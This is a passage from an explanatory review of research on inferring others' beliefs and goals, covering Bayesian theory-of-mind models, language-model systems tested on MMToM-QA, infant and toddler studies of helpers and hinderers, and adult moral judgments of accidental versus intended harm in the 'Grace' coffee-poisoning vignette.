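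Ying and colleagues gave the player only three equal units of probability to spread over the possible arrangements, which kept the list of combinations short. The probability of any claim can therefore be only 0, a third, two-thirds or 1, or a half once she has ruled something out. None of these values lies between 0.70 and 0.95, so the model, as the researchers ran it, applies "likely", "believes" and "must" in the same cases. It cannot represent a player who is 90% sure. Finer units would fix this but make the list much longer.

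### How the models compared with people

One group of participants watched the animations and wrote sentences about the player's beliefs. Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people before exclusions, rated some of these sentences, one group for her current beliefs and the other for her initial beliefs. The table gives each model's correlation with the average ratings.

| Model | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
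|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Player heads for the gem without planning to fetch keys | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Player already knows where the keys are | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o (best version) | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (best version) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The third row is the model from the earlier study, which assumes that the player knows everything. It reached 0.92 when she did, but fell to 0.10 when she might not. This drop is larger than the one the same assumption caused with the food trucks.

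GPT-4o received a picture of the maze, a description of the moves and people's ratings of four other sentences about the same scene. It still gave high ratings to many sentences that people thought unlikely. Both language models date from 2024, so these scores don't describe current models. The comparison also favours LaBToM, because the researchers fitted its thresholds to people's ratings and gave it an exact symbolic description of the maze. But when they gave GPT-4o a symbolic description instead of the picture, it did worse.

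Here too there was no real player whose beliefs could show whether the model or the participants were right, but some of their disagreements are informative. For sentences about what the player initially knew, the correlation between the model's and participants' ratings was only 0.31, even with the researchers' own translations. In one maze, the player walks confidently past two boxes towards a third. The model counts a true belief as knowledge, so it gives less than 50% to the sentence that she doesn't know which box holds the red key. People gave that sentence more than 50%, apparently because she had not yet looked inside. By that standard, "Grace knew it was poison" implies that she correctly believed it was poison and also that she had read the label or someone had told her.

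In the same maze, people also missed that the player's choice of which box to open first implied she had not thought the key was most likely in box 2. The model gave the statement that she had thought so a probability of zero, while people's ratings of it went up. If the player was choosing sensibly, the model was right, and matching people's ratings more closely would have made it less accurate about her beliefs.

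Both studies also found that people paid little attention to how probable a sentence was before the player moved. "There is a red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more arrangements than "there is a red key in box 1", so it should start with a higher probability. People rated it higher only if the player's moves gave evidence for it. The ratings fitted better when the model began every sentence at 50-50, which amounts to this formula:

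rating = P(moves | sentence true) / [P(moves | sentence true) + P(moves | sentence false)]

In the first study this raised the correlation for beliefs from 0.86 to 0.92, so the prior makes a modest difference in a maze, but it makes a large one in the coffee example. When the jar is labelled "toxic" and the pour is the evidence, the formula gives 95% to "Grace wanted to harm him" and 98% to "Grace thought it was sugar", compared with about 27% and 70% in the joint calculation. Each statement explains the pour much better than its denial does. Together they mean that Grace hated her colleague and killed him by accident, an explanation that gets 0.3% in the joint calculation.

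The key-and-door studies were not about harm, and someone deciding a case may consider priors more carefully than someone rating sentences about a game. But if people do answer this way, asking them separately about Grace's motive and her belief could produce two confident but inconsistent answers.

### Which beliefs people mention

An agent has countless true beliefs at any moment, but an observer describing her thinking mentions only a few. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) asked how people choose which beliefs to mention. In their version of the game, the observer knows the player's goal. Forty-one participants watched each scene and ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to describe her thinking that way. The researchers made sure all three were plausible.

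They compared the rankings with three measures:

- Accuracy is the probability that the statement is true, given what the player did.
- Informativity is how much the statement would tell a listener who can see the maze but has drawn no conclusions from the player's moves.
- Causal relevance is how much the belief mattered to the action. The model makes the belief false and checks whether the player would have acted differently, then makes it true and checks whether she would have acted as she did.

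Causal relevance alone correlated at 0.81 with people's average rankings, compared with 0.36 for accuracy and 0.43 for informativity. Accuracy and informativity together reached 0.68, and adding them to causal relevance raised the correlation only to 0.82. For example, when the player walks to box 1, it is more natural to say she thinks the blue key is there than to say she believes box 2 is empty, even if she has just looked in box 2.

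The researchers had already removed the implausible statements, which left accuracy little to explain, so its low figure doesn't mean that people are indifferent to truth. They also fitted the measures' weights to the same rankings, and causal relevance made much the same predictions as the other two measures combined.

The measure of causal relevance also takes account of how expected a belief is. If N is the probability that the player would hold the belief anyway, the score is

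[(1 − N) × necessity]^α × [N × sufficiency]^β

where α and β are fitted weights. When N is 1, the first bracket is zero and so is the whole score. This explains why nobody mentions that the player believes an open, empty box to be empty. It would also apply to Grace's belief that her colleague was going to drink his coffee. She almost certainly held it, so a witness describing her thoughts would probably leave it out. Yet a poisoner depends on that belief, and so does the person who disposes of poison in the nearest cup and accepts the result. A description that leaves it out is no evidence that she lacked it.

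### Poor plans and false beliefs

Someone can also cause harm without holding a false belief about what causes it. Suppose Grace knows that the powder is poison and tips it into a spare cup while she rinses the jar, meaning to wash the cup afterwards. She doesn't think that her colleague will reach for the cup. Her beliefs about the powder are true and her goal is harmless, but she hasn't planned far enough ahead.

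Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, built a model of agents who make this kind of mistake. Earlier models mostly assumed that an agent works out the value of every route in advance and then occasionally slips. In the new model, the agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead, follows that partial plan, and then plans again. Her search is imperfect, so she may overlook a better route. She can also slip while carrying out an action, such as by dropping a block in the wrong place. Or she can briefly confuse her goal with a similar one, as when someone spells "paer" instead of "pear" with blocks.

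They tested the model on two puzzles. In the first, an early version of Doors, Keys & Gems, the player wants a red gem behind two doors. She uses a key on the first door without collecting the other two keys, then gets stuck at the second door and can never reach the gem. People recognised that she wanted the red gem as soon as she unlocked the first door, even though they could see she would fail. The new model did too. The older kind of model shifted towards the yellow gem as her goal, because it was the only gem she could still reach without a key. In the second, a word puzzle, the older model treated "paer" as a step towards "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there than "pear" does.

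Across all the scenes, the new model's inferences about the goal correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 in the first puzzle (18 participants analysed) and 0.86 in the second (27 participants). When the only mistakes were slips of action, it did slightly worse than simpler models. An observer who assumes perfect foresight will make the same kind of error about harm that the older model made with the red gem, and take an unforeseen death for something the agent wanted.

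The agents in these experiments shared the observer's knowledge of the maze, so they never held a false belief about it. Participants did not have to tell a bad plan from a false belief. But this model and LaBToM predict different behaviour, most clearly in when the agent changes course.

A player with a false belief walks directly to the wrong box and turns back when she opens it. Her next moves make sense given what she has just seen. A short-sighted player turns back or gets stuck at a door she could see from the start, because she has reached the end of her plan. An observer who knows what the player could see at each step can therefore check whether she changed course after seeing something new. The two players also respond to different kinds of help. Telling a player where the key is will correct a false belief about the boxes but won't help someone who fails to count the doors. More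 time to think or a shorter route may help the short-sighted player but won't correct a false belief.

These signs can fail, because a player who thought that keys were reusable would also spend one on the first door and get stuck at the second. She planned well but was wrong about the rules, and her moves match those of someone who did not look ahead. Their play in the next maze separates them, because she has learnt the rule and saves her keys, while the short-sighted player may get stuck again.

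In Grace's case, a woman who thinks the powder is sugar might well put some in her own coffee, but one who knows it is poison and has only failed to think ahead would keep it away from her own cup.

An observer who ignores the possibility of poor planning overestimates hostility. In the coffee calculation, a harmless person who knew about the poison had a 0.001 probability of putting it in the cup. If poor planning raises that to 0.02, the probability that she was hostile and knew, given that the powder was labeled toxic, falls from 27% to 18%. The probability that she was harmless and knew rises from 3% to 35%, and an honest mistake about the powder accounts for most of the rest.

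People may find it easier to infer someone's goal despite a mistake than to identify the kind of mistake. When a scene contained a mistake, 81% of participants noticed it in the first puzzle and 70% did in the word puzzle. In the word puzzle, participants judged the goal well but correctly identified slips of action only 20% of the time. The kind of mistake matters when judging an accident, because a person who could not have known and a person who did not stop to think may deserve different amounts of blame.

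### Language models inside the calculation

All these models need a planner that gives the probability of each action for each goal and belief. Building one for a small maze is easy, but a household contains far too many objects and actions to list by hand. Some researchers therefore use a language model to estimate the probabilities. If someone wants a wine glass and believes the glasses are in the kitchen cabinet, a language model can estimate how likely she is to open the cabinet next, because it has learnt a lot about kitchens from text.

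The main test for such systems is MMToM-QA, which Jin and colleagues published in 2024. It has 134 videos of a simulated person looking for things in an apartment, with about 36 actions in each. Half of its 600 questions are about the person's beliefs and half are about her goals. A text-only version describes the scenes.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that converts video and text into a list of objects, places and actions. The program then compares two explanations, each consisting of a goal and a belief. At every step, it calculates the ratio of the action's probabilities under the two explanations. It sums the logarithms of these ratios, adds a term for how well each belief fits what the person has seen, and chooses the explanation with the higher total.

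Large language models know more about the world, but training them for a special task is expensive. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 videos from the same simulator and used it to steer a large one:

adjusted probability ∝ large model × (trained small model / untrained small model)

If the large model gives "opens the fridge" a probability of 0.2, and training doubled the small model's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the program doubles the large model's probability to 0.4. It then rescales the results to add up to one.

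The system answered 81.3% of the questions correctly, 4.6% better than the best earlier system, while people scored 93.0%. Without the special training, Llama 3.1 scored 65.2% in its smallest version and 69.4% in its largest, which has about 50 times as many parameters. Training on the simulated household seems to have helped more than size did. It is unclear how much the system learned about people and how much about that one simulator, although Zhang and colleagues also report gains in scenes that the training had not covered.

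The comparison between explanations does not account for how common each goal is. This may matter little when the choice is between a wine glass and an apple. In the toxic jar case, however, the label would be the only evidence counted, and the result would favor "hostile and knew" over an honest mistake by 19 to 1. The joint calculation, which included the prior, made the honest mistake more than twice as probable.

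A language model can also answer questions about beliefs directly, without a Bayesian calculation. Researchers have often tested this with false-belief stories. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. They describe early reports that language models did about as well as people, followed by studies in which small changes to the tasks led to wrong answers. These studies tested models from 2022 to 2024.

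Doering and colleagues' own system is a neural network trained on simulated pedestrians, and it uses no language model. The simulated town has 24 destinations in six categories. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of places she believes are open. Every place is open, so the only possible false belief is that one has closed. The network receives ten of a pedestrian's past walks, five recent ones and the start of the current one. It estimates her preferences and beliefs separately, then predicts her destination from those estimates and the current walk. If she used to visit a café often and has stopped, the network can treat this as evidence that she thinks it has closed.

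During training, the researchers gave the network the true preferences and beliefs from the simulator. They explain that without these labels, nobody could tell whether a system had inferred a belief or learnt a pattern of behaviour that tends to accompany it. The network trained with the labels predicted destinations better than networks given no information about mental states, and about as well as one that had the same training but did not have to base its prediction on separate estimates of belief and desire. The advantage of separate estimates is that people can edit them. When the researchers marked a place as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs, the network gave it a lower probability as her destination, though the effect was not simple.

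Doering and colleagues don't claim that behaviour alone is enough to identify beliefs. Their simulated pedestrians never change their tastes, so a lasting change in where they go has to come from a belief. A real person who stops going to a café may think it has closed or may no longer like the coffee, and this ambiguity, which the simulation removes, makes harm hard to judge.

### Real people whose information was known

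In *Satisficing Mentalizing*, Pöppel and Kopp tested models on the behaviour of real people. They recruited 122 participants online and recorded 687 completed walks through six mazes, in which participants had to reach an exit of a given colour. In the first condition, participants saw the whole maze and its only exit. In the second, they saw the whole maze and four exits, but couldn't see an exit's colour until it was in their line of sight. In the third, they saw where the exit was but only the part of the maze within three squares of them. The researchers therefore knew what information each participant had, but not what the participant guessed about the rest.

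People took less direct routes when information was missing. When they could see everything, over 83% of walks were within 20% of the shortest possible length. That fell to under 8% when the exits' colours were hidden, and to about 32% when the walls were out of sight.

Pöppel and Kopp then compared models with different assumptions about what the person knew. They scored each model by adding up the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each step, so a lower score means better prediction.

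| What the model assumes | Person saw everything | Exit colours hidden | Walls hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the exits and the walls | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 |
| Knows the walls only | 33.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Knows the exits only | 22.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Full model: allows for all of these | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| Switches between the first three | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 |

Among the first three models, the one with the correct assumption about what the person knew did best in every condition. So on average, behaviour carries evidence of what people know, though individual walks are less reliable. When the exits' colours were hidden, the model that correctly assumed ignorance predicted about 81% of walks better than the model that assumed full knowledge. In the other 19%, people walked more as if they knew where the exit was, perhaps because some of them guessed right the first time.

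Pöppel and Kopp did not check the inferred beliefs directly. They argue that predicting people's steps well in these mazes requires a reasonably accurate account of their mental states. But in one version of the second maze, where heading straight for the exit is almost the best route, a model with the wrong belief predicted better. For people who could see the whole maze, the model that assumed ignorance of the walls scored 10.5, while the model that correctly assumed full knowledge scored 11.8 (lower is better).

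The full model's overall score was 43.7, against 34.2 for the switching model, and it took more than ten times as long to run. This is limited evidence against joint inference, because the full model did not quite perform joint inference. It kept separate running probabilities for the goal, the exits and the walls and multiplied them together, so it did not preserve which beliefs went with which goals. For example, someone walking to the nearest exit may want red and think that the exit is red, or want blue and think that it is blue, but separate probabilities for goals and exits cannot keep those pairs together.

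The switching model starts by assuming that the agent knows everything the observer knows. It adds up how surprising each step is and considers other assumptions only when the total passes a threshold, which Pöppel and Kopp set at 20. This works well over a long walk, where a person who lacks information keeps doing surprising things. It would work badly for Grace. The observer would start by assuming that she knew about the poison. The first cup would add 4.5 to the total and a second less than 1, leaving it well below 20. That threshold suits mazes, and a lower one might suit cups of coffee. But even with a lower threshold, once the observer has explained the first cup by hostility, later cups would give him little reason to ask whether she knew.

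## Infants and children judging helpers who did not know

Observers in the maze and apartment examples inferred what an agent knew and wanted, but had no reason to judge it good or bad. To judge an agent that helps or harms someone, an observer also has to consider what the agent knew about that person's wishes. *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues, 2013) tested whether ten-month-old infants take this knowledge into account, and compared their choices with an inverse-planning model.

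### The lion and the two elephants

Each infant sat on a parent's lap and watched a puppet show. A lion looked through two openings in a wall, one with a toy duck in front of it and the other with a toy flower, then came through and grasped one of the toys. The toys changed places between rounds, but the lion grasped the same one all four times. Then doors blocked both openings, and the lion jumped up and down behind the wall without getting over it. Two elephants took turns lifting a door. One always gave the lion access to the toy it had grasped before, and the other to the toy it had not.

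The elephants' actions were the same in all three conditions. In the first, the elephants were on stage while the lion chose between the toys. In the second, they were away while it chose, so they could not have known which toy it liked. In the third, they were present, but the lion had only one toy to grasp, so grasping it showed no preference.

An experimenter who did not know what each elephant had done then held both up and noted which one the infant reached for first. When the elephants had watched the lion choose, 24 of 30 infants reached for the one that gave the lion its preferred toy. In each of the other conditions, 14 of 30 reached for the elephant that gave the lion the toy it had grasped before. The infants had looked equally long at both elephants' actions, so greater interest in one of them does not explain the result. Another 37 infants started the experiment but were excluded,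 mostly because they became upset.

### How the model combines knowledge with a social goal

In the model, the lion wants either the duck or the flower. A helpful elephant tries to bring about what it thinks the lion wants, a hindering one tries to bring about the opposite, and a neutral one picks a toy at random. The observer does not know in advance which kind the elephant is.

To judge an elephant, the observer must work out what the elephant thinks the lion wants. Hamlin and colleagues assume that the elephant infers the lion's preference using the same calculation as the observer, but only from what the elephant has seen. If it saw nothing, it cannot tell which toy the lion prefers.

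P(helpful | opens duck door) ∝ P(helpful) × P(opens duck door | helpful, what the elephant has seen)

Suppose, for illustration, that the lion has kept choosing the duck, and the observer thinks an elephant is equally likely to be helpful, neutral or hindering. An elephant that watched is 90% sure that the lion wants the duck. It opens the duck's door with probability 0.9 if it is helpful, 0.5 if it is neutral and 0.1 if it is hindering. If it opens that door, the observer's probability that it is helpful rises from 33% to 60%, and the probability that it is hindering falls to 7%. An elephant that was away thinks the lion is equally likely to want the duck or the flower, so it opens the duck's door with probability 0.5 whatever its intentions. Its choice is therefore no evidence about its intentions, and the three probabilities stay at 33%.

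These elephants know what is behind each door but not what the lion wants, whereas Grace was wrong about the powder. Grace would be ignorant in the same way as the elephants if she put real sugar in a colleague's coffee without knowing that he is diabetic.

### Simpler explanations of the infants' choices

An infant might reach for the same elephant without thinking about what the elephant knew. Hamlin and colleagues grouped these alternative explanations by what they predict in each condition. The table gives the predicted proportion of infants choosing the elephant that opened the door to the previously grasped toy. The last column shows how strongly the infants' actual choices favour the full model over each alternative.

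| Explanation | Elephants saw the choice | Elephants were away | Only one toy | Odds for the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 75% | 50% | 50% | – |
| Elephants know whatever the infant knows | 75% | 75% | 50% | 5.8 to 1 |
| Anything the lion grasps is its goal | 80% | 80% | 80% | 33.9 to 1 |
| Infants choose at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 116.6 to 1 |
| What the infants did | 80% | 47% | 47% | – |

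The odds are Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the infants' choices under one model by their probability under another. They are cautious because a model that predicts a preference is counted as predicting only that more than half the infants will show it. With the exact percentages the models predict, the odds are much higher, at 187 to 1 even against the strongest rival.

The comparison gives good evidence against random choice and against the idea that infants like anyone who helps the lion repeat what it did before. The evidence against the second row is weaker. That row also covers infants who attribute no intentions to the elephants and like whichever one gets the lion what it wants. Both versions make the same predictions as the full model except when the elephants were away, so the odds of 5.8 to 1 depend entirely on the 30 infants in that condition, who split 14 to 16.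 Someone who initially thought the full model and this rival equally likely would end up about 85% sure of the full model.

An infant who assumed that the elephants knew what she knew would treat an ignorant elephant as if it had chosen to help or hinder. This is the same error as in the food-truck model in which the student knows where everything is.

### Accidents by dogs that knew and dogs that did not

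The evidence about ignorance in the elephant experiment is that infants showed no preference, which could have many causes, including confusion. Woo, Steckler and colleagues (2017), in *Social evaluation of intentional, truly accidental, and negligently accidental helpers and harmers*, designed a test in which infants who understood accidents should prefer one puppet.

A tiger puppet wants a toy moose on top of a tall clear shelf. In the harming version, it struggles to put the moose there and succeeds, and a dog then knocks the shelf over. In the helping version, the moose starts on top and the tiger can't reach it, so knocking the shelf over brings it within reach. The dogs cause the fall in one of three ways:

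- The intentional dog watches the tiger's efforts, then runs to the shelf, pauses and pushes it over.
- The truly accidental dog is off stage during those efforts. It comes back, runs for a rubber duck and clumsily hits the shelf on the way.
- The negligent dog makes the same clumsy run, but it has watched the tiger and knows what the tiger wants.

Each of three experiments compared two of these dogs and tested 64 ten-month-olds. Half of the infants saw the dogs help, and the other half saw them harm.

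| Comparison | When the dogs helped | When the dogs harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional or truly accidental | 22 of 32 chose the intentional dog | 23 of 32 chose the accidental dog |
| Intentional or negligent | 17 of 32 chose the intentional dog | 20 of 32 chose the negligent dog |
| Negligent or truly accidental | 20 of 32 chose the negligent dog | 23 of 32 chose the truly accidental dog |

In the first row, the infants preferred the dog that meant to help and avoided the dog that meant to harm. But the two dogs also moved differently, since one pushed and the other stumbled. The harm result in the third row is better evidence about knowledge, because both dogs made the same run for the duck and differed only in whether they had watched the tiger. When the fall helped the tiger, more infants chose the dog that had spent longer on stage, although the preference was not statistically reliable,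 so they were not simply avoiding the dog with more stage time.

Woo and colleagues conclude that infants excuse accidents unless they result from negligence, but the data support this only weakly. The claim that infants treat negligent harm as close to intentional harm depends on the difference between 23 infants in the first row and 20 in the second, and a difference of three infants out of 32 could easily arise by chance. Woo and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small and that the difference between negligent help and negligent harm may be due to chance.

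"Negligent" also covers two possibilities here. The dog knows that the tiger wants the moose on the shelf, but viewers can't tell from the show whether the dog expects to hit the shelf. If it expects to and runs anyway, this is a side-effect harm; otherwise the dog is merely careless.

### A helpful rabbit that opens the wrong box

In both experiments, the ignorant puppets did not know what another puppet wanted. Woo and Spelke (2023), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, studied helpers who knew what someone wanted but were wrong about where it was. Their mistake is closer to Grace's mistake about the powder.

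Fifteen-month-olds watched a bear repeatedly choose one of two toys, each in its own box, while two rabbits looked on and helped. While the bear was away, a pair of hands swapped the toys. The rabbits either watched the swap or were absent. When the bear returned, one rabbit opened the box that now held the bear's favourite toy, and the other opened the box that had held it before the swap.

When the rabbits had watched the swap, 17 of 22 toddlers reached for the rabbit that gave the bear its favourite toy. When the rabbits had missed the swap, 19 of 24 reached for the other rabbit, which had opened the box where it last saw that toy and so gave the bear the wrong one.

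The elephant calculation gives the same answer. If a rabbit is 90% sure that the toy is still in its old box, it opens that box with probability 0.9 if it is helpful and 0.1 if it is hindering. Opening the new box, where the toy really is, is therefore evidence of bad intentions. The elephants' acts were uninformative because the elephants were ignorant, but the rabbit's false belief makes its act evidence of the opposite intention from the one its result suggests. The unpopular rabbit is like Grace in the companion story, who serves sugar from a jar labelled "poison". It tried to disappoint the bear and failed because it was wrong about where the toy was.

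Woo and Spelke then tested two other explanations. In the first experiment, the boxes were opaque only when the rabbits missed the swap, so toddlers who saw the opaque boxes might have thought the bear wanted a particular box. The second experiment used opaque boxes throughout. Woo and Spelke ran it over video calls with 48 toddlers, so they measured how long the toddlers looked at each rabbit when a voice asked whom they liked. The toddlers spent about 58% of their looking time on the well-meaning rabbit when it had a true belief, and 57% when it had a false one.

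The toddlers might also have liked the well-meaning rabbit because it copied the bear by opening the bear's original box. In the third experiment, with 24 toddlers, the hands swapped the toys while the rabbits watched and then swapped them back after the rabbits had left, so the well-meaning rabbit opened a box the bear had never gone to. The toddlers still looked at this rabbit more, for 58% of the time.

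When Woo and Spelke showed similar scenes to 55 six- and seven-year-olds, nearly all correctly said where the rabbits would look for the toy. The children also tended to judge the well-meaning rabbit nicer, even when it opened the wrong box. These results make it more plausible that the scenes convey what the researchers intended, but they do not show that toddlers understand them the same way.

Earlier findings that toddlers understand false beliefs have often failed to replicate. Woo and Spelke suggest that toddlers track an agent's beliefs more readily when its actions affect someone else, whereas most earlier studies showed a stranger looking for an object it wanted for itself. They know of no direct test of this idea in infants or young toddlers. The mistaken rabbit also did no real harm, since the bear only got a toy it liked less.

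### Why older children condemn accidents

Children several years older than toddlers often don't excuse a mistake, which is surprising if toddlers can. Killen and colleagues (2011) told children aged three to eight about a boy who, while helping a teacher clear tables, throws away a paper bag without knowing that it contains another child's cupcake. They asked the children what the boy thought was in the bag, whether he thought he was doing something all right, and, in a second study, whether he should get in trouble. Children who did not understand his false belief were more likely to say that he meant harm and to want him punished. Most five-year-olds understood it but still rated his intentions as only neutral. Children did not usually give him credit for good intentions until they were seven or eight.

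Ochoa, Rodini and Moses (2022), in *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children*, point out that the cupcake story never states the boy's intention, so a child has to assume he would have kept the bag if he had known what was in it. An observer who gives good intentions a low prior could fully understand his mistake and still think badly of him.

Ochoa and colleagues told children stories in which a character states his intention. In one story, Bobby finds a kitten in a bucket and a skunk in a bin, and says that he wants to make Jacob happy, or upset. The animals change places, either in front of Bobby or behind his back. Bobby then gives Jacob one of the containers. In the first study, of 64 children aged four and five, the five-year-olds who understood Bobby's false belief judged him by what he had meant to do, but the four-year-olds who understood it generally did not.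 In a second study, with 109 children and simpler stories, four-year-olds who understood the false belief could also judge his intention.

Neither change helped the children much with reward and punishment. They might work out that Bobby had meant to be kind but still not use this when deciding whether he deserved a treat or a timeout. When explaining these decisions, adults referred to mental states 88% of the time, compared with 39% for children who understood the false belief. Inferring a belief and a desire is therefore only part of judging harm. The food-truck model and its successors estimate mental states, but even perfect estimates would not predict what punishment a four-year-old would choose.

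Task demands probably explain some of the gap between toddlers and older children. A child listening to the skunk story has to remember who saw what, ignore a vivid bad outcome and answer in words, while a toddler only has to reach for a puppet. Woo and colleagues note that even adults judge accidents more harshly when their attention is divided.

The stories may also describe carelessness. In one that Woo and colleagues discuss, a boy throws a ball towards a bin and breaks a mirror. He could presumably see the mirror, so a child who blames him may think he should have been more careful. When researchers made clear that nobody had been careless, even young children tended not to blame the person who caused the accident.

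The two kinds of test also measure different things. The infants who saw the dogs knock over the shelf chose between two agents that had caused the same outcome, so the outcome could not influence their choice. A child who says that the boy with the cupcake should get in trouble might still prefer him to a boy who threw it away on purpose. This difference removes some of the apparent conflict, but it does not explain the rabbit results, where toddlers preferred the agent with the worse outcome.

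### Whether infants prefer helpers at all

All the infant experiments assume that infants prefer helpers to hinderers. The best-known evidence is a 2007 study by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, in which a character tries to climb a hill while one puppet pushes it up and another pushes it down. Infants of six and ten months preferred the puppet that pushed it up. Attempts to replicate this have had mixed results. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) reports a study run with detailed advice from Hamlin, in which half of the 32 infants chose the helper.

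A sample of 32 is too small to settle the question. If 60% of infants really preferred helpers, a study of that size would find a statistically reliable preference (at least 22 infants choosing the helper) only about one time in five. The ManyBabies Consortium, a network of laboratories that pool their infant studies, therefore tested the hill scenario with hundreds of infants in dozens of laboratories. The resulting paper, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, reports evidence against the preference in that scenario. The researchers conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or does not exist. The journal published a correction in 2025, but in 2026 researchers in the field, including Hamlin, still counted the study as a failure to replicate.

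This weakens the evidence from the elephant experiment most in the condition where the elephants were away. Infants' choices split evenly there, as we would expect if they recognised the elephants' ignorance, but also if they had no dependable preference for helpers.

It does not explain the positive results as easily. If infants had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur about once in 700 experiments. The toddlers who watched the rabbits changed their preference according to what the rabbits had seen, which a general lack of interest in helpers would not produce. Woo and Spelke also registered their methods and analyses in advance, which makes it harder to select a favourable result afterwards. The hill study did not vary what any character knew, so it did not test these findings directly.

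Still, the hill study is a reason to expect the effects in the knowledge studies to be smaller than first reported. The knowledge studies were also not independent, since Hamlin worked on the first two and Woo on the last two. A multi-laboratory test in which the helpers either see or miss the crucial event would be much more informative than another small experiment. However, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), a review of the consortium's first decade, concludes that some infant findings replicate well and others don't, and that current methods have limitations that larger samples alone cannot fix.

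The choice of scenario may matter too. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), infants watched videos at home in which one puppet returned a lost ball and another took it away. The infants looked more at the puppet that returned it. But when a puppet acted out of character in one of five events, the evidence for a preference was mixed or absent. Unlike people, the elephants and dogs in the knowledge studies always behaved consistently.

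### A kind character or a caring relationship

In Hamlin and colleagues' model, each elephant has a general tendency to help, hinder or stay neutral. But there is only one lion, so the infants might equally have concluded that an elephant was fond of that lion. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (Pepe, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested which conclusion infants draw, each with 52 infants aged 14 to 15 months.

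The infants first saw one character help a target push a boulder up a hill, while another pushed the target and boulder back down. In a new scene, a wall blocked the same target's way, and each of the two characters in turn moved it aside. The infants looked for 20.9 seconds on average when the former hinderer helped and 17.2 seconds when the former helper did, which suggests that help from the hinderer surprised them. When the blocked character was a newcomer, the times were almost identical (19.4 and 19.6 seconds). So the infants seemed to expect the helper to keep helping the same target, but had no such expectation about a newcomer.

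The infants' lack of an expectation is weak evidence on its own, because the newcomer may have made the scene harder to follow. They also showed no clear expectation when the helper had to choose between its old partner and a newcomer. In the last experiment, a helper chose B over A and C over B, then had to choose between A and C. Infants who ranked how much the helper cared about A, B and C should have expected it to choose C. Pepe and colleagues conclude from the four experiments that infants use helping to infer both that a relationship exists and how strong it is.

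It is still unclear whether infants see hostility as a lasting trait or as specific to a relationship. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin cite several studies in which infants expected a character to treat newcomers as it had treated others, which fits a lasting trait better. The answer affects which evidence should change an observer's prior. If hostility is a trait, Grace's kindness to the rest of the factory makes it less likely that she meant to poison her colleague, but if it is specific to a relationship, her kindness to others matters much less than how she had treated him.

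## Adults judging accidents when the belief is stated

Children who work out that someone made a mistake don't always excuse the person. Psychologists study how adults use beliefs in moral judgment by giving them stories like Grace's, which state what the character believed. The adults then rate how wrong the act was, or how much blame or punishment the character deserves.

### Four versions of the coffee story

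Young and colleagues combined two beliefs with two outcomes. The jar's label determines what Grace believes, and its contents determine whether her co-worker dies.

| | The powder is sugar | The powder is poison |
|---|---|---|
| Grace thinks it is sugar | Sweetened coffee | Accident |
| Grace thinks it is poison | Failed attempt | Successful poisoning |

The accident and the failed attempt are useful to compare because, in each, belief and outcome support opposite judgments. Young and Waytz report that participants in such studies almost universally judge the failed attempt morally worse even though nobody is hurt, whereas someone who judged by outcome would condemn the accident instead. Participants mostly excuse Grace for the accidental death, but still assign her some blame.

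The stories state Grace's belief, so participants know it for certain, but they still have to infer her desire. In the failed attempt, she thinks the powder is toxic, spoons it into her co-worker's cup and takes none herself, but the story doesn't state her motive. Using the numbers from the coffee calculation, the probability that she has a hostile goal is 0.4% if she pours the powder believing it is sugar, and 91% if she believes it is poison.

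Some stories leave the character's desire less clear. In one from *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* (Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues, 2016), Steve is filling a top shelf while Nathan works just below. Steve thinks the shelf will break under the next box, and he puts the box on it. The researchers class this as an intention to harm. But Steve might only have wanted to finish the job and not cared about Nathan, and we can't tell from a harsh rating whether a participant thought he wanted to hurt Nathan or just didn't care.

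Cushman (2015), in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, calls this design's simplicity its great strength but also its most serious flaw. The design treats "intent" as one thing, whereas people ordinarily think of an intentional act as involving a desire, a belief about what the act will do, and a plan that connects them.

### Belief, desire and outcome varied separately

In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) had already varied belief and desire separately. In one story, Jenny, a student in a sculpture class, welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Depending on the version, she wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to weld the metal, and she thinks the heat will travel down the metal or thinks the weld will hurt nobody. The metal then either burns her partner's hand, or the partner happens to let go in time.

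Cushman wrote the resulting eight versions for eight different settings. Each participant read one story from each setting and answered the same question about all eight on a seven-point scale. A separate group of 160 people answered each question. Average ratings varied across versions of the same story, and the table shows how much of that variation each factor explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
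|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should the agent be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief mattered most for every question. If Jenny means to burn her partner and the partner lets go, people think her act was nearly as wrong as if she had succeeded, but they are more willing to reduce her blame and punishment. These percentages depend on the stories, which mostly compared an injury with no injury. Outcome might well have had a larger share if the stories had compared a scratch with a death.

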